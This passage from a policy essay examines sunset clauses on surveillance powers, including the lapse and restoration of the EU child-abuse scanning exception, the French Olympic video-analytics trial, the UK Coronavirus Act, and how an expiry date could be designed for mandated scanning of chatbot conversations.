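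The extension was also meant to improve the evidence on scanning. In December 2023 the European Commission had reported that the companies' figures were too incomplete and inconsistent to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate. Council of Europe's *The Council of the European Union gives the final green light* notes that the extended rules required companies to report their findings in a standard format. Legislators therefore renewed the measure without good evidence about it, but the new reporting rules made it possible to have better evidence by the next vote.

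When the exception next came to a vote, on 11 March 2026, the European Parliament backed a shorter extension, to August 2027, by 458 votes to 103. Later that month it rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. The exception lapsed on 3 April.

Unlike Section 702, the EU rules had no transition that kept the permission in force. The centre-right EPP Group in the parliament said companies could no longer lawfully look for abuse material and report it. Its *Immediate child protection online is essential* claims that this meant up to 55,000 missed reports a day. The group was campaigning for the scanning to continue, and a report does not necessarily lead to a child being rescued, but the figure explains why many members did not want the gap to continue.

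The member states' governments then adopted their own version and sent it back to the parliament for a second reading. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026), rejecting or amending the text at that stage required an absolute majority of all members (360 votes). On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejecting it. The rejection failed despite having more votes, because members who abstained or stayed away in effect counted in favour of restoring the scanning. Opponents needed a larger majority to stop the scanning in July than supporters had needed to continue it in March.

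The parliament did have enough votes for one amendment, which excludes communications protected by end-to-end encryption. The governments accepted it on 23 July and restored the exception until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. Internazionale's *EU countries to restore interim measure* (2026) reports that the governments added that they might not accept the same exclusion in the permanent rules. France expressed serious concerns about the exclusion in a statement to the Council of the EU.

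A measure that was supposed to last three years will therefore have lasted more than six and a half, apart from the gap. But because of the deadline, companies can now scan less than they could before April, and users of encrypted services have a protection they probably would not have won if the 2021 permission had been permanent.

### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

In May 2023 France passed a law for the Paris Olympics that let the authorities try out algorithmic video surveillance, in which software checks camera footage for things such as abandoned objects, weapons, fires, sudden crowd movements, and people who have fallen or entered a forbidden area. The law prohibited facial recognition. The trial could also cover other large sporting, festive and cultural events, and was to end on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

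The law required an independent evaluation, but the Paris police chief, Laurent Nuñez, spoke in favour of an extension in September 2024, before the evaluation committee had reported. In January 2025 the committee found that the software's performance varied widely. It detected people in forbidden areas fairly well, but when the national railway company used it to look for abandoned objects, only 21 of 270 alerts were relevant.

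Parliament voted to extend the trial to March 2027 anyway, in a law about security on public transport. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The Council did not decide whether a longer trial of the software was justified. The government then proposed an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and the Senate passed the bill in June 2025.

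The evaluation of this trial had little influence on what happened when the trial expired. The law set no standard for the software to meet before Parliament could extend its use. It also did not require anyone to take down the cameras, which the authorities already used for ordinary surveillance, so restarting the trial requires only software and a new law.

### The UK Coronavirus Act

The Coronavirus Act 2020 is the clearest case of temporary powers that mostly ended. Parliament passed it in a few days in March 2020, with a two-year limit on most of its emergency powers. Every six months the House of Commons had to vote on whether those powers should "not yet expire". It approved them each time, by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and 484 to 76 in March 2021.

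Members had to accept or reject all the temporary powers together, so the votes put little pressure on ministers to end any particular one. But ministers ended several early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. Ministers kept a few for another six months, including rules that let people attend court hearings by video, and Parliament made the video rules permanent in another law.

One of the temporary powers let ministers extend, by up to a year in total, how long police could keep fingerprints and DNA profiles on national security grounds. The government justified this by saying that each case was hard to review during the pandemic, a reason that would disappear as offices reopened.

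This act ended more easily than the others partly because everyone could see infections, hospital admissions and deaths fall, and because many of its powers were expensive or unpopular. There is no comparable moment when most people agree that the danger of terrorism has passed.

The date also did not apply to the lockdowns in England, though many people assumed it did. Ministers had imposed them under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date. A future government could use it again without a new act of Parliament.

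### Whether sunset clauses restrain power

Legal scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses do more good than harm. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that they help harsh laws to pass, because legislators who doubt a bill accept it if it is temporary. On this view, civil libertarians who insist on an expiry date make such laws more likely to pass. Berman adds that the president's strong influence over counterterrorism policy makes renewal likely when the date arrives, so the mistakes stay in force.

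The 14 provisions that Congress made permanent in 2006 support her account of renewals. Her claim that expiry dates help laws pass is harder to support with the PATRIOT Act. The Senate approved it by 98 votes to 1 in a frightened country, and would probably have passed something similar without expiry dates. The French trial supports that claim better, because Parliament was allowing a disputed technology that it might have refused to adopt permanently.

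Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, defends expiry dates by examining a law without one. In September 2001 Congress authorized military force against those responsible for that month's attacks, with no end date. Presidents have since used the authorization to fight groups that did not exist in 2001. Lauenroth argues that an expiry date would almost certainly have produced a narrower law over time. This is hard to test, because Congress might have renewed the same words every few years, but it has never held the kind of vote on the authorization that forced changes to Section 215.

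In *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), Antonios Kouroutakis also defends them as a way for a parliament to recover power it has lent to the executive. John Finn, who studied sunset clauses in antiterrorism laws in 2010, was more sceptical that they lead to the careful deliberation their supporters promise. Both could be right about different votes. In 2011 most members of Congress renewed Section 215 without understanding how the government was using it, but in 2015 Congress rewrote it.

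Part of the difficulty is that an expiry clause may legally require a power's supporters to win a vote to keep it, but its opponents still have to answer politically for the next attack. *Transplantation*, a chapter on the development of counter-terrorism law, observes that legislators who want to let a power lapse have to show that the threat no longer exists and that ending the power will not lead to violence, which they can hardly ever do.

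Other objections concern police work. National Review argued that the public, the courts and officers should be able to expect a law to remain in force, and that an expiry date makes a proper power look suspect. An investigator may hesitate to begin a two-year case using a power that could expire in six months. The transition rules for Sections 215 and 702 solved this problem, but they did so by letting much of the surveillance continue after the powers expired.

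A more modest case for expiry dates also exists, and it does not depend on distrusting the police. *Assessing Surveillance Laws in An Era of Sunset Provisions* describes them as a way for Congress to experiment with different rules. But an experiment needs results and a legislature willing to act on them. In France, the results came in and Parliament extended the trial anyway.

### Ending a measure when the danger ends

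A legislature can also tie a measure to a condition instead of a date. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close once a good defence exists, so a measure could last until that defence exists. For example, if a government monitors people because somebody might use AI to design a deadly germ, the monitoring could end when vaccines, air filters and controls on DNA orders can contain such a germ.

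Ending a measure when a condition is met, instead of on a fixed date, is attractive because the measure would last exactly as long as its justification. A fixed date may arrive while the danger is still growing, or years after it has gone. But somebody has to decide that the condition has been met, and they may have little to gain from saying so.

Australia's contact-tracing law required the health minister to end data collection once the app was no longer needed to control Covid-19, or no longer likely to be effective, after considering advice from the government's medical experts. Officials then had to delete the data. The clause was well drafted, but the app ran for more than two years despite hardly ever finding a contact whom human tracers had missed. The government shut it down in August 2022, three months after an election had brought in a new minister.

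Deciding that AI is no longer dangerous would be much harder. The agency running the monitoring knows the most about the threat, but it would lose staff and money if the monitoring ended. AI companies would want to declare their products safe. A panel of scientists would be more independent, but it would need access to secret intelligence, and a government could appoint scientists who already agreed with it.

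Any of these would also face the imbalance of blame that leads analysts to pursue doubtful suspects, so it would tend to say it was not yet sure.

A legislature could reduce this problem by asking narrower questions than whether the world is safe from engineered germs, which nobody can certify. A panel could report whether every company that sells DNA checks its orders, how quickly factories can produce a new vaccine, and whether current AI models still give useful help to someone without training. The legislature would decide beforehand which answers would end the monitoring.

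Under the Australian law, collection continued until the minister acted. A stricter law would end the monitoring on a fixed date unless the panel certified that the danger persisted and the legislature then voted to continue. The condition could still end the monitoring before that date. Requiring a new decision for any extension resembles the rule for phone records in *La Quadrature du Net*, which lets a court check whether a threat still exists before the government extends its order.

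### Expiry dates in AI laws and proposals

AI laws contain many duties to review the rules and few dates on which the rules end.

| Law or proposal | Does it expire? | Review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | No | The European Commission must evaluate it regularly |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | No | A state department recommends updates to its definitions each year from 2027 |
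| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate bill, 2025) | Its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it | Regular reports to Congress |
| Chip Security Act (Huizenga's text, 2026) | No | Assessments for about five years |
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Exact conditions not settled |

The EU AI Act has one expiry date, which applies to the Commission's power to change parts of the law by itself, including the compute threshold above which general-purpose models face the strictest duties. That power lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This is almost the opposite of a sunset clause, since the people who want the power to end have to act.

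The Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to having an ordinary sunset clause. It would make developers of the most advanced systems submit them to a government testing programme that would last seven years. The bill mainly concerns companies and their models, so the public would lose little privacy even if Congress renewed the programme indefinitely.

A review without an expiry date is weaker because the law stays in force even if the reviewer is late or the legislature ignores the report. Such a review may be enough for a rule that makes companies publish their safety plans. Monitoring people's conversations is more intrusive, so the case for making it lapse by default is stronger.

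### A sunset clause for AI monitoring

Suppose a legislature requires chatbot companies to scan every conversation for threats to kill, and wants the requirement to end after three years unless the evidence supports keeping it. A single sentence setting an expiry date would not be enough.

Scanning orders would have to expire with the law. If a regulator could issue a five-year order the day before the law expired, users would be in the same position as the targets of Section 702. Police could keep the conversations they needed for a named criminal case, with a judge's permission, but opening a broad investigation before the expiry date wouldn't let them keep using the scanning power.

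The companies would have to delete the other conversations they had kept for scanning, and an auditor would need to check the deletion. The companies would also have to switch off the software, or at least the part that looked for what the law required. Otherwise, a company that wanted to keep scanning voluntarily could leave everything as it was. OpenAI and Anthropic already scan without any such law, so ending the legal duty would change little for their users unless the legislature also limited voluntary scanning.

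The government should publish its evidence at least six months before the renewal vote. Legislators would want to know how many conversations humans had read, how many users the companies had reported, how many of those reports proved unfounded, and whether less intrusive designs had improved. If the government missed this deadline, the law should expire on schedule and not be renewed until the figures were published. A secret interpretation of the law, like the one used to justify the bulk collection of telephone records, should carry no legal authority.

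Legislators would then need to vote on the scanning separately. If its supporters attached it to a defence budget or a rail bill, a member who opposed it might still have to vote for it to get the rest of the bill passed. The clause could forbid this, but a later legislature can usually change or ignore such a rule. A determined majority can always remove an expiry date, as Congress did for most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions.

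Advocates of monitoring reasonably worry that an unrelated dispute could let a power expire while it is still needed. Section 702 lapsed partly because of a quarrel over a digital dollar, and a similar gap in monitoring for AI-designed germs could lead to deaths. Letting old orders run for nine months avoids the gap, but it also removes most of the pressure to decide. A better solution is to hold the vote a year before the power ends. If the legislature refuses to renew it, or can't agree, the authorities have a year to strengthen other defences, and everyone knows the day the scanning will stop.
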